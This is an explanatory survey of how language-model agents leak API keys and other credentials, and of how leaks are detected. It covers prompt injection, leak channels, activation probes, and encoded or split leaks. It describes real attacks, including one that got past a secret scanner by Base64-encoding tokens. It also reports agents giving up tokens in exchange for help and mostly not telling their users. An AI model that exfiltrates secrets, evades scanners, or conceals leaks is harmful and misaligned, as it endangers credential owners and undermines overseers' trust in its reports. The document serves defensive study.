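# Credential exfiltration by language-model agents and how it is detected

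## What it means for an AI agent to leak a credential

An AI agent exfiltrates a credential when it moves a secret, such as an API key, access token, password or private key, to a recipient or channel that its task neither declares nor needs. The agent is a language model that can call tools to run shell commands, fetch web pages, send email or edit files, and that acts on the results. Whoever receives the credential can usually use the account behind it without further help from the agent. Some leaks are accidents, as when a key ends up in a log or a public file. Others happen because an outsider has planted text that steers the agent. Defenders look for leaks in the text the agent produces and in the model's internal numerical state while it computes that text.

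### Agents, keys and the context window

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. The model only produces text. When that text is a tool call, the scaffolding runs the call and adds the result to the context window, which is the text the model takes as input when it generates more. This cycle repeats, often with nobody watching the individual steps.

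Many useful tools require a login. If a developer asks an agent to read the new bug reports in a code repository and post a summary to the team's chat, the agent needs one token for the repository and another for the chat service. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a marketplace of "skills", downloadable bundles of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. It sorts the credentials involved into nine types, including cloud API keys, database logins, SSH keys and the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets.

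Credentials reach the context window in several ways. Some developers write them into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the window, although the security project OWASP advises against it. Others keep them in configuration files or environment variables, where an agent with a shell can read them. Chen and colleagues call this second arrangement "ambient authority", meaning that a skill running on the user's machine inherits every privilege of its host program, and nobody approves access to each key. Chauhan and Revankar (2026) use a more careful design in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*. They keep the real credentials in a store that the tool software consults, so the model can request a call without reading the key.

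The bug reports come from strangers and enter the same context window. Labels mark each piece of text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, but Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) point out in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* that these labels are conventions. The model receives one stream of tokens, and only its training inclines it to rank the developer's instructions above the rest.

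Serpa and colleagues also tested how reliable that training is. They put a random 16-character code in the system prompt of each model in a commercial catalogue, with an instruction never to reveal it, and had an attacking agent, steered by a human researcher, try to extract the code through conversation. Of 363 models, 296 disclosed it at least once. Of the other 67, 50 were still pending and the team had discarded 17, so none had been shown to resist. Because the code was not a working key and the attacker spoke to the models directly, we can infer little from this result about how often deployed agents leak credentials, but it is good evidence that telling a model to keep a secret does not reliably protect it.

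### Which transfers count

Whether an agent has leaked a credential depends on who receives it and for what purpose. An agent can properly send its repository token to the repository, but it leaks the token if it pastes it into a public bug report, even if it uses the same tool both times. Chen and colleagues therefore define leakage as any exposure of authentication material to a recipient or channel that is "neither declared by nor required for the skill's stated functionality". The definition fits agents in general if "skill" is replaced with "task".

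A detector that only searches for a credential's text cannot determine whether the credential has leaked, because legitimate requests that use the credential also contain that text. To distinguish leaks from legitimate use, someone has to specify where each credential may be sent.

Read literally, the wording also excludes a skill that announces it will copy the user's key to its author's server, because the channel is declared, even if the skill's work doesn't require the copy. Chen and colleagues seem to close this gap by exempting only *legitimate* declared use, which leaves a person to judge what is legitimate. In their study, three reviewers made the final decision.

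The definition covers both accidental and deliberate leaks, from a developer logging a key while debugging to a thief building a skill to steal one. Of the 520 leaking skills, 437 leaked through carelessness and 83 were malicious. An agent can also leak a credential without an attacker or a bug. Anthropic (2026), in comments to NIST, describes agents that stay within their permissions but pursue the user's goal in a way the user did not intend. In one example, an agent without email access relays a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. An agent could expose a credential similarly, by pasting it into a shared document because that was the quickest way to finish a job.

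For detection, accidental and induced leaks differ mainly in whether the key is likely to be disguised. Nobody has a motive to hide a key that leaks by accident, but an outsider who induces a leak and expects a scanner may get the agent to encode the key or send it in pieces.

### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

Outsiders typically induce a leak through indirect prompt injection, in which they plant instructions in content that the agent will read while doing someone else's task. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the chat. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a language model score CVs against a job description. One candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application.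 The recruiter never sees the text, but the model reads it along with the rest of the CV, and the candidate gets an interview.

When an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads, the agent may take a harmful action, which NIST calls "agent hijacking", whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer. Every tool that fetches text gives the attacker another place to plant instructions.

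The candidate had no power to approve the application himself, so he got a program with that power to approve it for him. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler on a commercial timesharing system. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it would also write debugging output to any file the user named. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

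Hardy could find no faulty line in the code that wrote the output. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's request, but no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. His remedy was a "capability", a reference that names a file and carries the permission to write to it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use that instead of its own permission.

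An agent with a repository token and a stranger's bug report in its context window is in the same position as the compiler, but David C argues that its problem is harder to fix. A programmer can mark parts of a database query as data, and the database will never execute them. A language model enforces no such separation; it predicts the next token from all the text so far. He calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix prompt injection. Training a model to favour the developer's instructions and marking outside text as data both help, but neither guarantees that the model will ignore instructions in that text.

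He advises limiting what a hijacked agent can do. One rule he passes on is that an agent reading a party's text should hold only that party's privileges. The rule is sound but restrictive. The agent in the example would have to give up both tokens before opening the first bug report, and it needs one of them to open the reports at all. Developers could split the work between two agents and give the one that reads the text nothing of value to hold. If they do not, detection has to provide some of the protection.

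### What the attacker can and cannot do

Chauhan and Revankar define a threat model, a list of what they assume the attacker can do. The attacker can write some of the content the agent reads and see some of what the agent produces. The attacker may see this output as the agent's user, as the owner of a web page whose planted text shapes the reply, or by inducing the agent to emit something observable, such as a link. The attacker may ask for the key itself, an encoded version, or a small part of it in each turn of a conversation.

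The attacker may know that the defenders run monitors and plant fake credentials. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, that a defence should hold even when the enemy knows its design. The attacker does not know the thresholds, the probe's weights or which credentials are fake, and cannot alter the model's weights, the system prompt or the monitoring software.

Chauhan and Revankar also exclude credentials that travel inside structured tool-call arguments. They concede that this is a severe blind spot, because many realistic agents use credentials mainly there. *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) considers the same attacker but includes attacks that exfiltrate credentials through a tool call. Its test agent has five tools and holds credentials in its system prompt. Including tool calls is more useful for studying agents, because their tool arguments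 can reach an outsider as easily as their replies.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) shows that someone can tamper with an open model before others download it, so that it sends out user data when a hidden trigger appears. Such a model can leak data without a planted document. NIST lists backdoored models as a separate risk from sound models that read hostile text. The distinction matters for detectors that read a model's internal state, because whoever trains the model might also train it to keep that state looking harmless. Revankar and colleagues mention this attack but did not test it, so their results hold only for models whose weights nobody has tampered with.

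### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its result to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. The list at a given token and layer is written *h*, and its numbers are called activations. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that both MIRAGE and *Caught in the Act(ivation)* use, has 28 layers, and its *h* has 3,584 entries.

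An activation probe is a small classifier that takes *h* as its input. To build one, researchers run the model on labelled examples, some of them leaks and some harmless, record *h* at a chosen layer and token, and fit a rule that tells the two groups apart. Revankar and colleagues use logistic regression, which has this form:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w·h + b

Fitting finds the weights *w*, one for each entry of *h*, and the offset *b*. Suppose *h* had only two entries, 2 and −1, and fitting gave weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and an offset of −1. Then z = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the score is about 0.82. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score rises as *h* moves along it. Some probes are more complex. Chauhan and Revankar measure how far the activations at several layers are from their average on harmless prompts, and feed those distances into a small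 neural network.

A probe can return its score before the model emits its first token, but it needs access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a closed model over the internet does not have.

A high score on test examples shows that something in the activations separates the two groups, but that difference may be trivial. Revankar and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to predict whether a model would encode a credential itself or use a tool to do it. The two cases separated perfectly even at the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up each token without using context, because the prompts ended in different tokens. After the researchers matched the final tokens and the credentials across the two cases, separation at that layer fell to chance, but the cases were still separable at later layers.

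### Thresholds, error rates and AUC

Most detectors, whether they read text or activations, produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score raises an alarm. Suppose that four leaks score 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30, and five harmless cases score 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags three of the four leaks, a true-positive rate (TPR) of 75%. It also flags one of the five harmless cases, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 20%. Moving the threshold trades one rate against the other:

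| Threshold | Leaks flagged (TPR) | Harmless cases flagged (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

AUC measures how well the detector ranks leaks above harmless cases, without using a threshold. To calculate it, we pair each leak with each harmless case, which gives 20 pairs, and count the pairs in which the leak has the higher score. Here there are 17, so the AUC is 17/20, or 0.85. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank harmless cases above leaks.

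Revankar and colleagues report an AUC of 0.518 for a detector based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. Given a leak and a harmless response, this detector scores the leak higher about 52 times in 100, which is close to useless. For their own probe, they set the threshold at 0.307, the 98.5th percentile of its scores on 500 harmless responses, so only seven or eight of those responses score above it. Chauhan and Revankar report a false positive rate of 1.5% for their probe on 1,000 harmless prompts, or 15 false alarms.

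Whether a 1.5% false-positive rate is tolerable depends on how rare attacks are. If an agent handles 10,000 requests a day and ten of them are attacks, the detector raises about 150 false alarms a day and at most ten real ones.

The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless cases the testers chose. Chauhan and Revankar's 1,000 prompts include legitimate tool use, which resembles an agent's ordinary work. The MIRAGE threshold was set using 500 responses from Alpaca, a general-purpose instruction dataset. Revankar and colleagues tell operators to recalibrate on their own traffic and to include harmless requests that involve encoding, because leaving those out is the main cause of excess false alarms.

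## How a credential gets from the agent to an outsider

A leak usually takes four steps. The credential enters the agent's context window, and something prompts the agent to disclose it. The agent then writes it into a reply, a file or a tool call, where an outsider reads it. Researchers have counted leaks at different steps, so their figures can differ even when the agents are equally likely to leak credentials.

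### Into the context window

Many coding agents start each session by reading an instruction file in which the developer describes the project and its conventions. Some developers also put keys in this file. The security company Radware searched for such keys in public repositories and reported in *The New .env* that, in two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a key this way, none of the project's other documentation contained the key. Developers seem to have put it in the instruction file specifically for the agent.

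Other keys sit in a configuration file or in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Documentation for MCP servers, the connectors that link a model to outside services, often recommends putting credentials in configuration files. TechRadar's *Over 29 million secrets were leaked on GitHub in 2025*, which covers research by the secret-scanning company GitGuardian, links this practice to more than 24,000 exposed secrets. The model cannot see a key in such a file until the agent opens the file or runs a command that prints it.

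Skill developers often expose keys to the model by accident when they forget to remove a line that prints a token for testing. In ordinary software the printed text usually stays on the developer's machine, but an agent's scaffolding puts it in the context window, where anyone who can talk to the agent can ask about it. Chen and colleagues found a Google Workspace skill that printed both its access token and the refresh token used to obtain new ones.

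To count such problems, they drew 17,022 skills at random from a marketplace of 170,226. They searched the code and the written instructions for signs of credential handling, ran 3,156 suspicious skills in a sandbox stocked with fake credentials, and reviewed by hand the ones that behaved suspiciously. The 520 leaking skills had 1,708 issues between them:

| Pattern | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
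| **Careless skills** | **1,371** | **437** |
| Credential printed to a log or other output | 1,007 | 352 |
| Credential written into code, documentation or configuration | 249 | 107 |
| Credential passed in a command line or web address | 110 | 77 |
| Credential left in temporary files or command history | 5 | 5 |
| **Malicious skills** | **337** | **83** |
| Remote control of the user's machine | 176 | 55 |
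| Disguised code | 116 | 34 |
| Theft of credentials by deception or from storage | 28 | 16 |
| Keyloggers and other data theft | 12 | 10 |

A skill can appear in several rows, and the table omits five malicious issues that involve cryptocurrency mining or persistent access. Chen and colleagues report that printed credentials account for 73.5% of issues, which is correct for the 1,371 issues in careless skills, but the share of all 1,708 issues is 59%. The two largest malicious rows describe how attacks worked, so they do not measure how many credentials attackers took.

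The random sample gives a solid estimate that about 3.1% of the skills on this marketplace leaked credentials in February 2026, by the researchers' definition. The true share may be higher, because their code analysis followed a credential only within a single function. They did not measure how often people ran these skills. Their definition also counts a key that a skill prints into the context window, even if nobody asks the agent for it. Only 68 skills, or 0.4% of the sample, sent credentials to an attacker-controlled address.

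An agent can also read credentials it doesn't need. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a case that the network-security company NordLayer observed with a monitoring product. A quality-assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a GitLab token in a configuration file that also held production passwords, a token for an internal human-resources system and credentials for a business-intelligence service.

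The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an external AI service each time. In a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. It then acknowledged the leak and advised the engineer to replace the credentials.

No attacker took part, and TechRadar reports no misuse of the passwords. An assistant that runs on an external model has to send its tool output to that model's provider. But the task needed only one token from the file, and a command that returned only that token would have kept the other credentials from being sent. The case does not show how common such leaks are, because NordLayer chose it from the sessions it monitors and TechRadar does not report how many sessions there were.

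### What prompts the disclosure

If an agent has access to a credential, an outsider may only have to ask the agent for it. This happened in March 2026 at METR, a research organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running agents on a personal rented server behind a Google login. The researcher had "vibe-coded" the application, or written it mostly by prompting an AI, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login. For several days, anyone on the internet could reach the system. An attacker found it and prompted an agent to reveal the API key for its model provider.

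The attacker also added their own login key to the server and used the stolen API key for three weeks to run publicly available models. METR values this usage at about $600,000, although the models' developer had given it the credits for free. Because METR was not paying, it had no natural limit on spending, and at the time it could not set one on keys of this kind. Its evaluations also use many tokens and produce many spurious errors, so staff were used to seeing both. They eventually realised that the extra usage did not belong to any evaluation and traced it to the server.

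The broken login let the attacker talk to the agent directly, so they did not need to plant any text. A scanner on the agent's replies might have stopped the key from leaving. Without one, the first sign METR recognised was the key's usage, and by then the attacker had spent the credits. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible.

One incident cannot show how often agents leak credentials, but there is evidence of a market for stolen access to AI models. Google's threat-intelligence group found that the average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign that Amazon observed in October and November 2026. The attackers' agents took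 model keys from exposed AI applications and used them to pay for further searching. The attackers' records listed hundreds of targets, though Amazon warns that not all of them were necessarily breached. Neither report distinguishes keys that an agent disclosed in conversation from keys stolen in other ways.

NEVAN, a system-prompt audit by Serpa and colleagues, tested more systematically how readily models disclose a secret on request. Of the models that the researchers could test, 296 (86%) disclosed the secret code. Most of the successful requests were harmless-looking language tasks, such as translating or rewording text, and most took a single message. A random code normally passes through translation unchanged, so the attacker received it intact.

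Serpa and colleagues counted a success only if the exact code appeared in a reply, so NEVAN measures verbatim leaks. A code leaked in pieces or in an encoded form would not have counted. They saw a partial leak from one model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and left it out of the total.

The 86% includes any model that disclosed the code even once, however many attempts it took, so it is also not the chance that a given request will succeed. The targets were chat models without tools, so the audit did not test whether they would obey a planted document or send the code to a third party. The system prompt called the secret only a "code", and a model might better protect a secret it knew was an API key.

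The 50 models that did not disclose the code include most of the newest ones from the large laboratories, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The older GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 disclosed it. In the last stage of the campaign, about 2,700 further conversations produced only one more success, which suggests that the remaining models are considerably harder to persuade but does not prove that they are secure.

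Agents may also trade a credential for help. TechRadar's *Study finds AI agents will share secrets if they get offered help* describes a test by the company AE Studio in which coding agents had to repair a broken pricing service while guarding a secret token. A forum of 24 other agents had the solution, but a newcomer had to hand over the token and run a setup script to get it. The agents gave up the token in 15% of 181 trials, compared with 2% on ordinary forums. GPT-6.1 Sol refused in all 50 of its trials, while two cheaper models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, accounted for much of the leaked material. The researchers designed the forum to tempt the agents, so the 15% rate applies to behaviour under that pressure, not to everyday work.

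Of the 43 agents that handed over a token, only eight told their users without being asked, although all 43 confirmed it when questioned. A user who relied on the agent's own account of its work would usually have missed the leak.

With indirect prompt injection, an outsider can make the request without talking to the agent. Chen and colleagues ran each suspicious skill three times in ordinary use and three times with hostile text planted in the content it read. Of the 437 careless skills, 237 leaked at most once in the ordinary runs but at least once with the planted text. More than half of these skills could therefore have passed a test that used only ordinary input.

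Chen and colleagues state that 466 of the 520 leaking skills expose credentials "during normal execution", which is hard to reconcile with their finding that only 283 leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The 466 probably include skills that leaked only once in ordinary use, or only in response to planted text.

### The channels and who can read them

The channel through which a credential leaves determines who can read it and where a defender could stop it:

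| Channel | Who can read the credential | Where a defender can check |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reply | The user, or anyone who has gained access to the chat | The reply, before the user sees it |
| Tool argument, such as the text of an email or forum post | The recipient, and the user only if they inspect the call | The arguments, before the tool runs |
| Web address (URL) | The owner of the server and anyone who can read its logs | The request, before it leaves the network |
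| Commit or comment | Everyone with access to the repository | The change, before the agent publishes it |
| Log or printed output | Everyone with access to the log, and the model's provider if the text enters the context window | The output, before the scaffolding passes it on |
| Stored settings or transcript | Anyone who can read the files on that computer, and the public if someone publishes them | The file, before anyone commits it |

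A web address can carry a credential because the part after the question mark can contain almost any text, and the server receives that text with the request. The agent may make the request itself, or it may put the address in its reply as a link for the user to follow. Serpa and colleagues list a 2024 case in which a message in a public Slack channel led Slack's AI to leak data from private channels through such a link.

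Commits and comments can reach the largest audience. In a 2025 case, a planted GitHub issue led an assistant to publish a developer's private repository data. Accidental leaks through commits are easier to count. GitGuardian found secrets in about 3.2% of the public commits that developers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, roughly twice the rate for GitHub as a whole. The agent may not have caused the difference, because people who rely on coding agents may be less experienced or may work on projects that need more keys.

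Deleting a published credential does not necessarily end the leak, so the owner has to revoke the credential. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, developers removed credentials from 107 repositories, but the credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies.

Settings files can leak credentials that a developer only meant to use once. Claude Code asks permission before it runs a terminal command, and if the developer tells it to stop asking, it saves the approved command, including any password in it, to a settings file. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of these files, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*.

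Some leaks bypass the model. Chen and colleagues found a skill that advertised weather forecasts but contained a script that read the user's credential file and sent it to an attacker's server. Because the credential never had to enter the context window, the theft would have been missed both by a scanner that read only the agent's text and by an activation probe trained to recognise a credential in the context. To stop this kind of theft, defenders have to inspect the skill's code or restrict what its scripts can read and where they can connect.

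### Leaks behind a harmless reply

An agent can send a credential out through a tool call and still give the user an ordinary answer. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened with an assistant the researchers built around Qwen2.5-7B. In every run, the user asked the assistant to summarise a web page. The software automatically fetched the page and put its contents into the context window, which also contained a secret. The researchers had planted an instruction in the page to send the secret to a server they controlled.

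The user saw the request and the final summary, but not the steps between them. The user might not have seen the planted instruction either, because in some runs the researchers put it in the page's description, metadata that browsers do not normally display. In other runs they put it in the title, the body text or the text of a link. They also varied whether the address led straight to the page or through redirects, and whether they instructed the agent to send the secret in one request or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

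The agent contacted the researchers' server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88% (the paper's abstract gives about 89%). It never did so in 120 control runs with harmless pages. Lan and colleagues report that in 95% of the successful attacks, the secret left only through network requests while the final reply looked harmless, so a check on the reply would have missed it. But a scanner that reads tool calls could have found the secret when the agent sent it in one piece, because the exact string was in the arguments of the web request.

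Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs when told to send the secret in a single request, but in only 185 of 240 when told to send it in four pieces. A longer instruction gives a small model more chances to make a mistake.

A request to the server might not contain the secret, so Lan and colleagues report a second measure, Leak@k, the share of runs in which any part of the secret appears in the first *k* requests. Leak@1 was 96.7% for single-request leaks and 26.3% for split leaks. The researchers interpret the drop as a gain in stealth.

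Their definition does not support that interpretation, because a single fragment is enough for a run to count. A split leak that worked as intended would therefore score as high as an unsplit one. The low score suggests that the agent often sent something other than the secret, or that the measurement missed fragments. The first request contained some of the secret in about 61% of all 480 runs, which is a more cautious estimate of credential leakage than 88%.

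The split-leak results also appear inconsistent. Leak@3 was 15.8%, lower than Leak@1, although any run that leaks in its first request has also leaked within its first three. Lan and colleagues define a completion rate, the share of runs in which all four pieces arrive, but give no value for it, so the experiment does not show how often an outsider could have rebuilt the whole secret.

These rates don't carry over directly to deployed agents. The researchers made the attack easier by placing the secret in plain view, giving the model a minimal system prompt and spelling out how to call the tool. They call their success rates a lower bound because their planted instructions were simple, but given the other conditions, the rate in practice could be higher or lower.

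They also suggest that larger models could be more vulnerable, because such models follow instructions and use tools more reliably. They tested only one small model, so this remains a conjecture. The newest models in NEVAN were resistant, as was GPT-6.1 Sol in AE Studio's test. This is some evidence against the conjecture, although neither test used planted web pages.

### Which defences stopped the requests

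Lan and colleagues then tested several defences against one version of the attack, in which an instruction in the body of the page asked for the secret in a single request. They ran each condition 30 times:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which a request reached the server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking the page as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
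| Warning and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of approved domains | 100% | 0% |
| Rules against suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The warning told the model to treat web content as data and never to follow instructions in it. It prevented a third of the attacks. The tags had no effect by themselves. Adding them to the warning reduced successful attacks from 20 to 17 out of 30, which could easily be chance.

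The list of approved domains gave the clearest result. The agent tried to contact the attacker's server in every run, and the software blocked every request because the server was not on the list. This defence does not depend on the model's judgement or the request's contents, so it should stop encoded or split leaks to unapproved servers as well as verbatim ones.

The rules against suspicious addresses also blocked every request, but the test's design may have made this easier. The rules reject addresses whose path contains certain words, including "collect", and the researchers' server used that word in its path. An attacker who chose a more neutral word would avoid this rule.

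The results for the two content filters are difficult to interpret. Both inspect a request after the model has written it, so neither should change how often the model tries to send one. Yet attempts fell from 100% to 23.3% with the keyword filter and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes reformatted the secret when the keyword filter was on, and avoided random-looking values when the other was. They don't explain how the model could have known that either filter was active. Any reformatted secret that got past the keyword filter would have reached the server, but none did.

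The second filter blocks long values with an entropy above 4 bits per character, where entropy measures how evenly a string uses different characters. The paper's example key has an entropy of about 3.85, so the filter would have let it through. These two results are weak evidence that content filters work.

Even with a list of approved domains, an attacker may be able to route the data through an approved site that they have compromised, or through one that forwards requests elsewhere. The list in the experiment had only four domains, which would be too restrictive for an agent that has to open links from strangers. Lan and colleagues also reject asking the user to approve every request, because this would remove much of the benefit of automation and users often could not tell a legitimate request from a malicious one.

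For agents that need wider web access, they recommend comparing requests across a session to find secrets sent out in pieces. They also propose tracking which outside text influenced each tool call, so that the software could block a request prompted by a web page even if the request's contents looked harmless. They tested neither proposal.

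## Verbatim and encoded leaks compared

A filter that checks an agent's output can fairly easily recognise a credential that appears as its exact string, but a plain text search will miss one that has been transformed, even in a way that anyone can reverse.

### What encoding changes and what it keeps

A computer stores each character of the fake credential KEY-1234 as a byte, a group of eight bits that can also be read as a number, so K is 75 and E is 69. Hexadecimal, or hex, writes each byte as two symbols from a set of sixteen, which turns the credential into 4b45592d31323334. Base64 regroups the same bits in sixes and writes each group as one of 64 printable characters, which gives S0VZLTEyMzQ=, where the equals sign is padding.

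Neither result contains KEY-1234, so a search for that string misses both. But anyone can recover the credential from either one without a password, because the rules are public.

The Base64 form also depends on the text before the credential. Adding an x to the front of KEY-1234 changes the encoded form to eEtFWS0xMjM0, which shares no run of three characters with the earlier result. A search for the Base64 form of a key can therefore miss the same key inside a longer encoded text. Hex is easier to search because an extra letter only adds two characters at the front.

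A lossless encoding preserves all the information in a secret because it gives every possible secret a distinct output. A secret of 16 random characters, drawn from the 26 lowercase letters, 26 capitals and ten digits, has 62^16 possible values, or about 4.8 × 10^28. It therefore contains 16 × log2 62, or about 95, bits of information, all of which reach the recipient after encoding. The hex version has 32 characters and the Base64 version has 24, but the extra length adds no information.

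The same arithmetic applies to partial leaks. Each character carries about 6 bits. A thief who has eight of the sixteen characters still has about 218 trillion possibilities to try, while one who has fourteen has only 3,844. Characters known in advance carry no bits. For example, some GitHub tokens begin with "ghs_", and leaking those four characters reveals the token's type but none of its secret characters.

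### Mechanical, semantic and split forms

A mechanical encoding applies a fixed rule to the characters, whatever they mean:

| Rule | What KEY-1234 becomes |
|---|---|
| Hex | 4b45592d31323334 |
| Base64 | S0VZLTEyMzQ= |
| ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet | XRL-1234 |
| Reverse order | 4321-YEK |
| Character codes | 75, 69, 89, 45, 49, 50, 51, 52 |

ROT13 leaves digits and punctuation alone, so five of the eight characters in KEY-1234 stay the same. Chauhan and Revankar's test suite also includes homoglyphs, which are characters from other alphabets that look like the originals. A person would still read the string as KEY-1234, but a computer comparing character codes would find no match.

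Some mechanical codes lose information. *COVERTLENS* (Gross, Lee and colleagues) gives the example of an attacker who asks a model to leak a user's password in Morse code, which does not distinguish upper from lower case. A random 16-character secret has about 13 letters on average, so the recipient would have about 8,000 combinations of upper and lower case to try.

A semantic encoding hides the credential in the choice of words. In an acrostic, the first letters of the words spell it out, as "Kindly email Yusuf" spells KEY. Revankar and colleagues studied nine families of encoding, including acrostics, chains of synonyms, word lengths and the positive or negative tone of sentences. These forms look like ordinary prose, but they require a lot of text. If each sentence carries one bit through its tone, a 95-bit secret takes at least 95 sentences.

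An agent can also leak only part of a credential, or send all of it in pieces, as Lan and colleagues instructed their agent to do in *Silent Egress*. The pieces may be exact copies, such as "KEY-" and "1234", but neither matches the whole string, and a scanner that searched for "1234" alone would flag a lot of harmless text. An attacker can also encode a credential and then split the result.

### How the two kinds of leak differ

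| | Verbatim leak | Mechanical encoding | Semantic encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a stored copy of the credential | Yes | Usually none | None |
| Recognisable format | Keeps its prefix, length and character set | Usually loses the prefix, but may look like Base64 or hex | Looks like prose |
| Visibility to a human reader | Many readers would recognise a key | The reader may notice an odd string but not what it contains | The reader may notice nothing |
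| Risk that the model garbles it | Low | Higher if the model encodes it inline, close to zero if a tool does | High |
| What the form suggests about intent | Little | Depends on the agent's usual work | Usually deliberate concealment |

Garbling matters because a credential with one wrong character doesn't work. If a model gets each symbol right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a 16-character alphanumeric secret written as 32 hex digits would arrive intact about 72% of the time. A recipient who suspects one wrong character in the decoded secret still has only 16 × 61, or 976, alternatives to try, and may be able to ask the agent again.

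*StegoMemory* (2026) measured how often models correctly hide a message in ordinary-looking text. On average across seven types of attack, OpenAI's o3 refused 39% of the time and produced a malformed encoding 12% of the time. Qwen2.5 refused 8% of the time and produced a malformed encoding 41% of the time, so both models encoded the message correctly in about half of cases. DeepSeek-V3, which rarely refused and made fewer mistakes than Qwen2.5, succeeded in 76% of cases.

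These rates are probably too high for credentials. In the paper's example, the hidden message is the word SECRET, which a recipient could recognise even with a letter wrong, but they couldn't spot and fix an error in a random key the same way. If the agent has a code interpreter or a shell, the attacker can avoid such errors, because ordinary software encodes a string of any length without mistakes.

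### Encoding as a sign of intent

People encode data for many reasons besides disguise, so an encoded credential does not prove theft. Base64 exists to carry data through systems that accept only certain characters. In one common web login method, the browser sends the username and password in Base64 with every request. Developers who use Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many servers, write secret values in Base64 in its configuration files. An agent that edits such a file and commits it to a public repository has leaked an encoded credential by accident.

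Even attackers have reasons other than concealment to encode data. Zhang and Pei built a tampered model that puts stolen data into a web address, encoded in a variant of Base64 designed for web addresses. They describe the encoding as light obfuscation that provides no real confidentiality.

An encoded credential is therefore stronger evidence of an attack when the agent rarely has a legitimate reason to send one. Suppose that 100 of a million actions are attacks, and that half of the attacks send an encoded credential. If one in 1,000 harmless actions also sends one, there will be about 1,000 harmless cases and 50 attacks, so fewer than 5% of the encoded credentials will come from attacks. If the agent's work rarely involves encoding, and only one in 100,000 harmless actions sends an encoded credential, the share rises to 83%.

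The form of a leak also matters, because it is hard to think of an ordinary reason to spell an API key in the first letters of an email. But even clear evidence of concealment would not show that the model meant harm, because it may have followed an outsider's instructions.

A verbatim leak can also be deliberate. If nothing scans the channel, a thief gains little by encoding the credential and might garble it.

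### Comment and Control

Three attacks from April 2026 show both kinds of leak on the same platform. The security researcher Aonan Guan carried them out against AI agents in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs in a code repository. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University assisted him. Guan called the method "Comment and Control" because the planted instructions arrived and the credentials left through GitHub, so the attacker needed no server.

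ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026) reproduces Guan's account, in which two of the agents leaked credentials verbatim. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed code changes for security flaws, read hostile text in the title of a proposed change and posted its model API key and a GitHub token in a comment, as if they were a security finding. Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its API key in a comment on a public issue. Anyone who opened either page could copy the credentials.

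The third agent, GitHub Copilot, had more protection. Its software removed sensitive environment variables from the shell, scanned the agent's changes for secrets before publishing them and blocked connections to unapproved sites. Guan got past each of these defences:

- The shell's own variables were clean, but other processes on the same machine still held the credentials, and the agent could read them there.
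- The scanner looked for the prefixes of GitHub tokens, and the agent had encoded its output in Base64, so the prefixes no longer appeared.
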